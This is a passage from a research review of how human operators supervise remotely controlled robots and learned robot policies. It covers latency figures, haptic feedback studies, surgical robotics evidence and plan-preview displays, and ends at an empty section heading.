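Delay affects drivers most directly because they base every small correction on an old picture and can easily overcorrect. They can compensate by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot more slowly as the delay grew, but they also strayed further from the path. With longer delays, drivers often "move and wait", giving one command and pausing until they see its result.

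A supervisor can't pace the robot like this, because the policy keeps moving it while they watch. But they don't have to steer through the delay until they take over, and their reaction time may matter far more than the delay. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds. The arm in the example would travel another 2.65 meters in that time, compared with 12.5 cm during the link delay.

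An extra quarter of a second may do no harm when an operator answers a question, since the vehicle is often waiting, but the scene can change before the answer arrives. An operator might correctly confirm that a crossing is clear just before a child steps into the road, so the vehicle has to check the answer against its own sensors. In a reply quoted in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the robotaxi company Zoox promises that its vehicles do this and would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the operator's information was stale. Markey's office doubts such assurances because a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an operator.

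### The delays that vehicle companies reported

In February 2026, Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their vehicles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way latencies from their replies:

| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | — |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | — |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
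| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | — |
| Nuro | 200 ms | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures | No figures |

At 40 km/h, a car travels 2.8 meters during Waymo's overseas delay and 5.6 meters during May Mobility's worst case.

The companies' published figures are hard to compare because they don't show which stages each company counted. In the Luxembourg car, the video took 193 ms to reach the operator, but only 15 ms of that was spent on the network. A company that counted only the network would therefore seem much faster than one that also counted the camera and screen.

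At Motional, the operator's picture is 300 ms old and the round trip takes 380 ms. Halving the round trip would give an age of only 190 ms, so it helps to report the delay in each direction separately.

Most of these operators only give advice. Tesla's operators can also drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), which makes the lack of latency figures from Tesla more worrying.

### The 300-millisecond threshold

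Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

The figure comes from a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, which compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that the 300 ms delay clearly made driving worse in difficult tasks, such as steering around pylons, but that people could often tolerate it in simpler or slower tasks.

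This threshold can't be compared directly with the companies' figures, because *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) describes the 300 ms as a round-trip delay, while the companies gave one-way delays. Waymo's 250 ms for overseas operators would become a round trip of about 500 ms, above the threshold, if the return journey was equally slow. Delay figures from experiments can also differ in what they include. In one condition, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 300 ms to a simulator that already had a delay of about 413 ms, so the total was around 700 ms.

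Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, also put the threshold at 300 ms. They had 20 people steer a simulated car through two lane changes marked by cones, with delays from 0 to 900 ms. Drivers hit more cones once the delay exceeded 300 ms, but their distance from the ideal path was not significantly greater at 400 ms than at shorter delays, and only rose clearly at 500 ms. More importantly, the cones were stationary and in plain view, so the experiment tested how well people could steer around a hazard they could already see, not whether they would notice one.

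A threshold of 300 ms is therefore a rough warning for people driving through tight spaces. A delay below it gives little assurance that a supervisor will catch a problem in time. The robot arm in the example has a round-trip delay of only 250 ms, and it still moves 12.5 cm in that time.

### Drivers who did not notice the delay

An operator who knows that the picture is old can try to allow for the delay, but Jernberg and Andersson (2025) found in *Operating in the Unknown* that people often don't notice it.

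In one of the four experiments, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 km away. They followed lines, drove a slalom, reversed into a simulated loading dock and parked. The round-trip delay was 155 ms at baseline, but the researchers raised it to 295 or 495 ms for some laps without telling the drivers. Most drivers noticed that something had changed at the longest delay, but one noticed no difference between any of the laps. Some drivers blamed the extra difficulty on wind at the track.

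In the other three experiments, people drove in simulators with delays of up to 289 ms. Of the 88 people who did not know about the changes in delay, only three mentioned feeling or suspecting one. Others blamed the brakes, the steering or their own tiredness. An operator who blames tiredness has no reason to suspect that the robot is further ahead than it looks.

But these drivers apparently adjusted to the delay without recognizing it. They drove about as well as another 26 people who knew the exact delay, and neither group had more major accidents. The simulations included hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus, so the result is fairly reassuring for attentive drivers with delays below 300 ms. However, the drivers repeated the same course, and some braked early where they remembered a hazard. The test track had no other road users, so the experiment there can't show whether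 a delay of 495 ms would have made anyone miss a pedestrian.

### Do operators miss more hazards?

Three other simulator studies counted crashes when drivers faced sudden hazards. The largest was *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators’ performance in inter-urban conditions* (2023), in which drivers had to respond when the car ahead braked sharply.

| Study | People | Delays compared | Difference in crashes |
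|---|---|---|---|
| *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators’ performance in inter-urban conditions* | 72 | 50 and 250 ms | 20% higher at 250 ms |
| *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* | 29 | 50 and 150 ms | None at 50 ms, three at 150 ms |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25 | 100 and 300 ms, added to about 413 ms | 2.3 times as high with 300 ms added |

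Crashes were more common with the longer delay in all three studies, but they were too rare for any of the differences to be statistically significant. In the study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the plausible effect of the longer delay ranges from about 30% fewer crashes to more than seven times as many.

A crash count also doesn't show whether the driver overlooked the hazard or saw it and braked too late. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) came closer to measuring detection in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*. They showed 37 people short street videos at a mock remote-driving station and asked what hazards they had noticed. People identified more hazards when the display drew boxes around them. An empty stroller and parked bicycles were visible on the screen, but seven people did not regard them as hazards because they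 did not foresee that a child might emerge from the hidden space nearby. The study did not vary the delay, so its results can't show whether delay makes people miss more hazards.

A poor connection can also slow the operator's reactions. When bandwidth falls, the system must compress the video more. In *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues tested how this compression affects people's responses to moving obstacles. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues report that the two poorest levels of image quality significantly slowed reactions.

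None of these experiments measured which hazards people noticed while supervising a policy under different delays. The best evidence about delay comes from drivers, who are already watching the road closely with their hands on the controls.

### Showing where the robot is now

A predictive display estimates where the robot has moved since the camera captured the image and draws that position on the screen. This seems to help most when the delay is long.

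In *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices drove a simulated robot over rough ground with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum between the Earth and the Moon. When the display showed the robot's predicted path, the median time to reach the target fell from 210 to 135 seconds, and people paused less often to wait for feedback. A display that showed only when each command would take effect did not measurably help. Operators apparently needed to see where the robot would end up and found it hard to work this out from timing alone.

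Predictive displays may help little when the delay is short. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* tested a display that marked the car's expected position 150 ms ahead. The display did not significantly improve crashes, driving time or workload. When drivers turned left across traffic, their hardest braking was about twice as hard with the display and a 150 ms delay as with no display and a 50 ms delay. The marker's distance ahead of the car was the car's speed multiplied by the delay, so the marker vanished while the car waited to turn and reappeared when it moved off. The study suggests this may have startled drivers, which could explain the harder braking.

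A predictive display can estimate the robot's current position, but not the current state of everything around it. In the arm example, it would draw the gripper 7.5 cm ahead of its position in the video. The glass would stay where it was in the latest video frame, even if someone had since pushed it into the arm's path. The estimate of the arm's position could also be wrong if it assumed a steady speed and the policy had just changed the arm's direction.

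Graf (2024), in *Far Out*, developed the Predictive Corridor, a display that shows the vehicle's expected position and the area it would still travel through if the network failed. An operator can use it to avoid driving toward a place where suddenly losing the connection would be dangerous.

### Stopping when the link is too slow

Many systems stop the robot automatically if the link becomes too slow or fails. *Transmission line latency*, from VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, limits a remotely driven tow truck to 200 ms of video delay and 50 ms of command delay. At its top speed of 5 km/h, the truck moves about 35 cm during the two delays combined. Another VALU3S test case requires a safety stop when the command delay reaches 150 ms. The lane-keeping program that Khalil and Kwon tested also checks for stale frames and brakes if it persistently fails to detect the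 lane.

Robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull over if they can't reach an operator in time. This limits how far a vehicle travels without help, but the office points out that it assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop by itself. Stopping can also be unsafe for a robot arm, such as when it is holding a pan over a flame or pinning someone's hand.

An automatic stop responds to the state of the link, not to what the robot is doing. If the delay stays just below the limit, the robot can knock over a glass without triggering a stop. The link can also fail and trigger a stop while the robot is working well. A learning system that treats this stop as a takeover could label the policy's good behavior as bad.

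## What goes unnoticed without force and touch?

A remote operator can miss a dangerous contact even when the picture is sharp and has no delay, because the force between a robot and an object can increase greatly without visible movement. A person handling the object directly would feel this force in their skin and muscles, but an operator with only a screen has to guess how strong it is.

### Twenty newtons in less than a pixel

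Suppose a policy lowers a gripper onto a plate but aims 1 mm too low. The plate stops the gripper, and the robot pushes down as it keeps trying to reach its target. For small movements the contact behaves roughly like a spring, so the force F is the stiffness k multiplied by the position error x. With an illustrative stiffness of 20 newtons per millimeter (N/mm) for the arm, gripper and plate together:

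F = kx = 20 N/mm × 1 mm = 20 N

A gripper pressing on a plate with about 20 N, the weight of two liters of water, looks to the operator much like one pressing with 1 N. If the camera's view is 1 m wide and the image is 640 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.56 mm, so a 1 mm error in the gripper's position shifts the image by at most 0.64 of a pixel. The shift may be smaller still, because some of the give is in the robot's joints.

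Soft objects reveal more. du Pasquier, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Wearable Pneumatic Device for Continuous, Closed-Loop, Bidirectional Tactile Interaction*, made three elastic cubes for a touch experiment. With the same camera, a robot would have to press this hard to squash each cube by one pixel:

| Object | Stiffness | Force for a one-pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| Soft cube | 0.63 N/mm | 1.0 N |
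| Medium cube | 1.77 N/mm | 2.8 N |
| Firm cube | 3.35 N/mm | 5.2 N |
| The plate in the example | 20 N/mm | 31 N |

A closer camera makes small movements easier to see. If its view is 10 cm wide, a 1 mm movement covers 6.4 pixels. But if the gripper pushes directly away from the camera, even a close view may show very little of the movement.

### What the operator sees, and when

Different kinds of harmful contact leave different visible signs, and most of the signs come late.

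| Contact | Visible sign | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping too hard | A soft object bulges or creases, while a glass may look normal until it cracks | Often only once the object is damaged |
| Slipping | The object moves relative to the fingers | After the slip has begun |
| Scraping | A scratch, or an object that shifts | Often after the arm has moved off the mark |
| Jamming | Something stops moving | After the force has begun to build |
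| Pressing on a person | Dented skin, a flinch or a look of pain | Usually after the person has felt it |

Excessive grip is especially easy to miss because it can look like success. *GIFT* (2026) compared two policies for grasping and holding a cup with a robot hand, only one of which received estimates of fingertip force. Both grasped the cup in all 25 attempts, so either would have looked successful to a supervisor, but the policy without force estimates squeezed with a typical force of 2.55 N, against 1.20 N for the other. The difference could matter a great deal with a more fragile object, and a learning method that treats a supervisor's silence as approval would label the harder grip as good enough.

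A slip takes time to become visible. A mug sliding through the fingers at 2 mm per second needs about 0.8 seconds to move by one pixel. With the 0.95 seconds of delay and reaction time from the earlier robot arm example, a correction would take effect about 1.7 seconds after the slip began. By then, the mug would have slid 3.5 mm, or fallen if the slip sped up.

A jam can be more dangerous because the force keeps growing. Suppose a peg sticks in a hole while the policy keeps commanding it forward at 5 mm per second. With a stiffness of 20 N/mm, the force rises by 100 N every second. After 0.3 seconds the peg is one pixel behind where it should be. If a correction arrives 0.95 seconds later, the force will have reached about 125 N, unless the robot limits its own force. The operator would also have to realize that the peg should be moving, since a jammed robot looks much like one that has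 paused.

When a robot presses on a person, the best warning is probably the person's own reaction. But someone who is asleep or has little feeling in a limb may not react, and their face may be out of frame or hidden by a privacy filter. A bruise may not show until the robot's arm has moved away.

### Force feedback and tactile feedback

Engineers can give an operator a sense of contact in two main ways. With force feedback, motors in the controls push back when the robot meets resistance, so the operator feels the overall force in their muscles and joints. Tactile feedback acts on the skin and can show where an object touches the robot's finger and whether the contact is moving. If a robot is holding a key, the operator can feel through force feedback that the fingers have closed on something hard, and detailed tactile feedback could let them feel the key turning.

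Force feedback is harder to provide over a distance. Du Pasquier and colleagues explain that hard contacts and communication delays can make the controls unstable, and that engineers restore stability by scaling down the forces. A remote operator may therefore feel the most important collisions less strongly. Feedback to the skin alone avoids this instability because it does not move the operator's controls.

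*The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) reports that people with numb fingertips grip objects much harder than necessary, drop them more often and depend more on their eyes. In one experiment described in *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery*, people with anesthetized hands kept objects from slipping, but only by gripping harder, and an onlooker might not have noticed the extra force.

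### Adding the fingertip to force feedback

Kota and colleagues tested how much tactile feedback adds when an operator already has force feedback. People controlled a simple robot finger that moved vertically and horizontally. A sensor on the finger recorded the shape of each contact, and a pad of 32 tiny inflatable domes, 3 mm apart, reproduced it under the operator's own fingertip. Force feedback stayed on throughout, while the pad had four settings:

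- off;
- all the domes rising together at any contact;
- the upper and lower halves rising separately;
- all 32 domes rising separately.

Each person completed 48 trials, 12 with each setting. In one task, 12 people pressed one of two buttons 1 cm apart without seeing them. In the other, 10 people rolled a peg forward to a stop and back with their view blocked. The researchers recorded everyone doing the task with a bare finger and measured how far the robot's path deviated from this natural movement.

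| Task | Change in time, full pad against no pad | Change in deviation from natural movement |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | −46% | −77% |
| Rolling a peg | −33% | −28% |

Without the pad, some people pressed in one place after another until they hit the right button. In the peg task they often slipped off the peg, and sometimes missed it. From force feedback they knew they were touching something, but they had little idea which button it was or where the peg lay under the finger.

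A cruder signal was sometimes enough. Raising all the domes together helped greatly with the buttons but made no significant difference with the peg, where force feedback already indicated contact. For the buttons, raising the 32 domes separately was not significantly better than raising them in two halves, perhaps because each button raised only a few domes.

Kota and colleagues also trained two policies on the peg-rolling demonstrations. The policy that learned from people using the full pad succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts (92.3%), and the one that learned from people without it succeeded in 12 of 19 (63.2%). With so few attempts, the gap in success could be due to chance. The first policy was also 29% faster, a statistically significant difference.

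The operators could not see what they were touching, so the pad would probably help less if they had a good camera view. The experiment is good evidence that force feedback leaves out important details of contact. But it measured movement and time, not damage, so it doesn't show how often an operator would crush or scratch something.

### Showing force on the screen

A display can also make force visible, which could help a supervisor, who may not have a hand on the controls to feel it. Shim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two such displays in *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, with 15 people who wore a headset and controlled a pair of robot hands by moving their own bare hands.

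The task was to lift a paper cup with the fingertips of both robot hands, carry it 45 cm and set it down upright. Each person tried three times with a heatmap that colored the robot's fingertips according to force, three times with arrows showing the strength and direction of the force, and three times with no force display. They could clearly see the contact in every condition. An experimenter inspected the cup after each attempt and counted any visible crease as a failure.

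| Outcome of 45 attempts per display | Force arrows | Force heatmap | No force display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup deformed | 13.3% | 35.6% | 44.4% |
| Cup dropped | 51.1% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Success | 35.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% |

The difference in deformation was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the differences in drops and overall success were not. Both displays made the work feel easier. On a scale from 0 to 100, average workload was 65.7 without a force display, 45.8 with the heatmap and 39.7 with the arrows.

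Shim and colleagues raise the possibility that the arrows encouraged people to grip so gently that they dropped more cups. Having more drops and fewer creases could still help someone judging the robot over video, because a dropped cup is much easier to notice than a small crease.

Force arrows did not make up for a poor view. In a second task, 14 of the same people tried to lift a box by inserting the robot's fingers into openings on its far side. They succeeded in 57% of attempts with arrows and 61% without. When the display made the box partly transparent, success without arrows rose to 79%.

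### Feeling pressure as the view gets worse

The experiment by du Pasquier and colleagues gives mixed support for the idea that touch helps most when the operator can see least. They fitted air-filled fabric pouches to the two fingers of a robot gripper and to the operator's thumb and index finger. When the gripper squeezed something, the pouches on the operator's fingers pressed on the skin in proportion to the squeeze. This skin feedback conveys only the amount of pressure on each finger, not the detailed pattern that Kota and colleagues reproduced.

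Twenty-five people took part, but malfunctions left usable results from only 19 for the remote handling tasks. Participants picked up a hacky sack, a small sand-filled bag, and moved it to a mark on a table. The researchers chose this object because a bad grip on it is hard to see. Participants worked with a direct view, a view that the robot partly blocked, and only a camera on the robot's wrist, each with and without the pouches.

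| View | Change in applied pressure | Change in time | Change in path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.2% | −21.8% | −14.6% |
| Partly blocked | −23.1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Camera only | −7.2% | −25.6% | −28.9% |

The changes in time and path length were not statistically significant. Average frustration fell significantly, from 52.9 to 45.3 out of 100.

The pouches reduced pressure least in the camera-only condition, which is the closest to remote operation. This is weak evidence because people seem to have done the camera task last, after plenty of practice. But it is still a reason to doubt that simple pressure feedback solves excessive grip over video.

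### Evidence from robotic surgery

Surgeons have worked through robots with little or no sense of touch for about two decades, so surgery provides the largest body of evidence. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the da Vinci 5, introduced in March 2024, was the first surgical robot with force feedback to receive approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. *Tactile Feedback in Robot‐Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Colan, Davila and Hasegawa, 2024) found that detailed tactile feedback is still largely confined to research.

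*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) pooled 56 studies with 768 participants. It covered haptic feedback, which includes both force feedback and feedback to the skin. It measured the effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A value above 0.8 counts as large.

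Feedback reduced the average force by 0.83 and the peak force by 0.69. The benefit varied a lot:

| Group or condition | Reduction in force (g) |
|---|---|
| People without surgical training | 0.98 |
| Novices with medical training | 0.68 |
| Experts | 0.15, not significant |
| Force feedback | 0.96 |
| Feedback to the skin | 0.36 |
| Both together | 1.39 |
| Inserting catheters | 1.72 |
| Cutting tissue | 0.16, not significant |

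(The figure for novices comes from the study's table, while its text gives 0.84.)

Surgeons guide catheters through blood vessels using low-quality X-ray or magnetic resonance images, so the large effect for catheters fits the idea that touch matters more when images are poor. The weaker effect of feedback to the skin might also help explain the modest results with the air-filled pouches.

### Can skilled operators see force?

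Some surgeons argue that experience makes artificial touch unnecessary because they learn to judge force from how tissue stretches and moves, a skill sometimes called visual haptics. The small effect for experts in the pooled studies supports this claim, although it rests on only ten observations. *Force-based assessment of tissue handling skills in simulation training for robot-assisted surgery* also found that experts used less force than novices and intermediates on a da Vinci robot. The experts may have judged force more accurately by sight, or simply learned gentler habits.

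In a more direct test, 25 surgeons judged membranes without touching them. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* reports that 67% of the experts identified which quarter of a membrane contained a hidden metal clip, compared with 37% of the non-experts and the 25% expected from guessing. The experts clearly picked up something from the picture, but a third of them were still wrong.

Computers can also estimate force from video under good conditions. For *Exploring video recognition models for force estimation in small bowel surgical retractions*, Wang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 videos of an instrument pulling a silicone bowel with forces of up to about 5 N, then trained models to estimate the force from the images alone. The best model had a typical error of about 0.32 N on bowel shapes or camera angles that were not in its training data.

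However, the instrument never blocked the view of the bowel or pulled toward or away from the camera, and the bowel was soft enough to stretch visibly. The plate example is almost the reverse, because the object is stiff and the movement is smaller than a pixel.

Visual haptics therefore seems to be a real skill with a fairly narrow range. A surgeon may spend years learning how one kind of tissue behaves, while the operator of a home robot has to judge cups, plates, fruit and people. The skill also depends on seeing an object deform before it is damaged, but by the time a crease showed in the paper cup, the cup was already damaged. Without a force display, Shim and colleagues' participants deformed 44% of the cups even with a clear view, although only two of the 15 had operated a robot remotely before.

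Experts may sometimes benefit from feedback too. *Can you feel the force just right?* tested conventional surgical instruments that vibrated more strongly as the force rose, with 15 surgeons and 42 novices. As a group, they used significantly less force when stitching and tying knots. In a case study by Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, force feedback helped the experienced operators but gave novices more to think about. This is the opposite of the pattern in the pooled studies, but the case study had only five participants and reported only qualitative observations.

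### Driving a robot and watching one

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who were controlling the robot or instrument. As in the camera experiments, they knew their own commands, including how far they had closed their fingers, whereas a supervisor may not know what commands a policy is sending.

One of du Pasquier and colleagues' tests was closer to supervision. The gripper squeezed the elastic cubes with a fixed movement while participants faced away and felt the pressure through the pouches. Participants compared the stiffness of two cubes correctly 91.4% of the time, about as well as with their own hands (90.1%). So people can interpret a robot's touch without controlling the robot, at least when they know a squeeze is coming and have nothing else to do.

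In surgery, a remote mentor has watched for excessive force during a real operation. *International Telepresence‐Assisted Robotic Colorectal Surgery Using the da Vinci 5 System* (Minagawa, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgeon in South Korea who advised on an operation in Japan for 40 minutes, using an ordinary computer and monitor. The picture included a gauge that showed how hard the instruments were pulling. When the gauge rose, the mentor told the local surgeon to relax the tension, move the grip and change the direction of the pull. The mentor evidently acted on the gauge, but this was a single operation, with no comparison to show what the mentor would have noticed without it.

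*Adjacent-room dual-console Remote Surgical Training (ReST) with takeover capability* (Spirito, Sciorio and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 training sessions on pigs in which the tutor sat in a neighboring room with 15 in which the tutor sat in the operating room. The tutors could also take control. Trainees' median scores for "force sensitivity" were 3.4 and 3.5, with no significant difference. But supervisors in the operating room scored the trainees by observation, and nobody measured the actual forces, so the scores can't show whether the tutors missed moments when a trainee pulled too hard.

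Observers' ratings may also be unreliable. *Evaluating the evaluators* found that crowd-sourced raters using the same scoring system did not distinguish novices from experts in two kinds of robotic operation. The raters were judging overall skill, of which force is only one part.

No published experiment seems to have tested what supervisors of learned policies miss without force and touch. Researchers could show people the same grasp at safe and excessive forces, with and without a force display, and count how often they take over.

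## What inside the robot can the operator not see?

Even with a clear view, a fast link and a sense of touch, an operator would observe only what the robot does. The reasons for its behavior lie in its internal state, which can mislead the operator in three ways:

| Internal state | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's condition | A shoulder motor is overheating | An arm moving normally until it stops or sags |
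| The policy's view of the scene | The policy has not detected a person at the table | An arm moving along a clear path |
| The policy's intentions and uncertainty | The next second of motion turns toward a glass | An arm moving straight ahead |

### Heat, wear and lost position

The robot's condition is usually the easiest to display because robots already measure much of it, including battery level, temperature and motor load, which also gives a rough idea of contact force. Sensor faults are harder to display because the robot may have no record of them.

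Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who regularly worked with robots in fields such as search and rescue, farming and mining. They described robots that misjudged their own position, and a fruit-harvesting robot that failed to park at the right time because its wheels had worn down. A robot looks the same on a map whether or not it has lost its position. The operator may notice the error only when the camera shows a wall where the map shows open floor.

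### What the policy has detected

A policy can miss a person who is clearly visible on the operator's screen. People often misjudge what a robot can see. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) tested ways to correct this with 41 people on an assembly task. People judged most accurately when the limits of the robot's view were marked directly in the workspace, but they took longer to interpret this marking.

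But these markings show only what the robot could have detected. The robot may still miss an object inside the marked area, and there may be no simple way to display this. Many learned policies go straight from images to motions without producing a list of objects, so they have no "person detected" signal to put on the screen.

### Action chunks

Human-gated learning relies on the supervisor accurately predicting what the robot will do next, as *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out. This is difficult because many current policies choose a short sequence of motions in advance, called an action chunk:

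A_t = (a_t^(0), a_t^(1), …, a_t^(H−1))

Here H is the number of steps in the chunk that the policy produces at time t. The robot executes the first B steps, then the policy discards the rest and produces a new chunk from fresh camera images. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 30-step chunks at 20 steps per second, so each chunk covered 1.5 seconds. The policy replaced each chunk after 10 steps, or half a second. In *FailureSpot* (2026), the policy π0 predicts 50 steps and executes only five.

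The start of a chunk can look safe even when a later part is not. Suppose a robot executes all 30 steps of a chunk, which takes 1.5 seconds, and the arm turns toward a glass at step 20, one second in. With the 0.95 seconds of delay and reaction time from the earlier arm example, an operator who reacts to the visible turn can't correct it until 1.95 seconds after the chunk begins, when the chunk is already over. If the display had shown the whole chunk at the start, the correction could have taken effect after 0.95 seconds, just before the turn.

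Replanning more often reduces this danger because the policy can drop the turn before the robot reaches it. *Learning to Assist* (2026) treats frequent replanning as a practical remedy for "false commitments" by robots that work with people. But frequent replanning also makes a preview less reliable, so the operator may take over to prevent a turn the robot would never have made.

### Two policies pass a person

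Suppose a robot arm carries a pan of hot soup past someone sitting at a kitchen table, 30 cm from their shoulder. Policy A detected the person and planned a route around them. Policy B did not detect the person because their dark sweater blended into the chair, but its usual route happened to leave the same gap. The motion and the video are identical in both cases. The operator sees the person, judges that 30 cm is enough, and does not take over.

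Bayes' rule shows how much the operator's silence says about whether the policy detected the person:

P(detected | no takeover) / P(missed | no takeover) = [P(detected) / P(missed)] × [P(no takeover | detected) / P(no takeover | missed)]

The operator sees the same thing in both cases, so the last fraction equals 1. If the odds that the policy had detected the person were 9 to 1 beforehand, they are still 9 to 1 afterwards.

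The policies differ in what they would do if the scene changed. If the person leaned 30 cm toward the pan's path, policy A would move the pan away and policy B would hit their shoulder. Testers could therefore tell the policies apart by varying where a dummy sits.

If "unsafe" refers only to the outcome, the learning system seems to have made no mistake, since nobody was hurt and Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) labels individual actions rather than whole policies. But if "unsafe" includes the risk of hitting someone the policy never detected, policy B's pass was a false approval. In either case, a record of such passes is not evidence that policy B is safe around people.

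### How a robot's record changes people's corrections

Operators who can't see why a robot moves as it does may judge it partly by its past performance. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put colored shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it.

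Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the other half. The researchers also varied the arm's path, which was efficient, "legible" (exaggerated to reveal the goal early) or misleading. Each combination of competence and motion had 10 participants.

| Outcome | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
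| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, efficient motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and miss more of its failures, but the opposite happened. They suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail.

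Legible motion had no significant effect on either kind of error. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to think more expressive movement would make a robot's intentions clear to operators.

The miss rates also imply that an operator's silence is less reliable with the weak robot than with the competent one. The weak robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts and the competent one in 16. At those miss rates, failures would make up about 26% of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts and 1% of the competent robot's. The paper instead gives 4.1% and 7.1%, and concludes that silence is less reliable with a competent robot, but those figures are inconsistent with its own miss rates.

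These people stood beside the arm and knew which hole was correct. Remote operators, who have a worse view and often a less clear-cut task, would probably miss more.

### What prompts people to step in

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) looked at when people made corrections in the same task. Its data cover 120 people, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. The data come from the same research program, so the two studies are not independent.

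Researchers trained a model to predict whether and when a person would first correct a robot arm. The model used seven features of the arm's motion, such as how directly the gripper headed for the correct hole, how sharply it changed direction and how efficient its path was. It predicted corrections better than a model that used only efficiency, and no single feature dominated. Many people waited until the end of the movement to correct the arm. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyze separately.

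All seven features describe the arm's visible path in relation to its goal. The study didn't test whether information about the robot's internal state would have changed people's decisions, but it shows that visible motion largely predicts them. In the soup example, policy B's motion gives the operator no reason to step in.

### Showing the robot's plan

One remedy is to show operators the policy's plan. Experiments with such displays have produced better-trained policies but have not shown that operators catch more unsafe actions.

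In experiments by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, the operator wore a headset that showed the gripper's next 1.5 seconds of motion in the real workspace, and could take over before the robot carried it out. With five episodes of corrections per condition, average success for one type of policy rose to 70.3% with the preview, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without it. For another type, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%.

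However, the new method also trained the policy to avoid the plans that operators had rejected. When the researchers kept HG-DAgger's training method and added only the preview, the results were mixed:

| Task | Success without preview | Success with preview |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% |

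These figures describe the trained policy, and the researchers did not count how many unsafe motions the operators caught. The operators also watched the real workspace, so they did not have to judge depth on a flat screen.

The preview makes some of the operator's decisions easier to interpret. When the operator hands back control, the method treats the latest displayed plan as accepted and does not train the policy to avoid it. Handing back control is better evidence of approval than simply not objecting, because the operator could at least see the plan.

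In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed a supervisor the next second of a simulated car's predicted path, in red if it led to a collision. After 10,000 training steps, the policy succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best alternative and 1% for EIL. This result combines the effects of the display and a new training method. The software predicted the path by assuming that the car would repeat its current action for the whole second, so the display did not show a true plan.

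Displaying a plan doesn't ensure that people use it. In the tunnel study by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, the map showed the robot's planned path and a panel reported errors, but novices still cited visible signs such as stalling as their reasons for intervening.

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* compared a headset with a phone for showing people a robot's planned path. The 30 participants shared a cluttered room with a four-legged robot and were shown its next 4.5 meters of travel. The headset improved their basic perception of the robot, but not their understanding of what it was doing, their ability to anticipate it or their awareness of the room. Eye tracking suggested that people wearing the headset no longer needed to look at the map, but looked at the headset's graphics instead of their surroundings.

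Catching errors earlier also may not produce the best training data. In a simulated drawer-opening task in *TimelyDAgger* (2026), a policy trained with immediate expert takeovers succeeded 42% of the time, while one trained with the same amount of expert data but with takeovers delayed until step 80 succeeded 78% of the time. A preview might therefore prevent damage during training but give the policy less practice recovering from its mistakes.

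### Alarms for a busy operator

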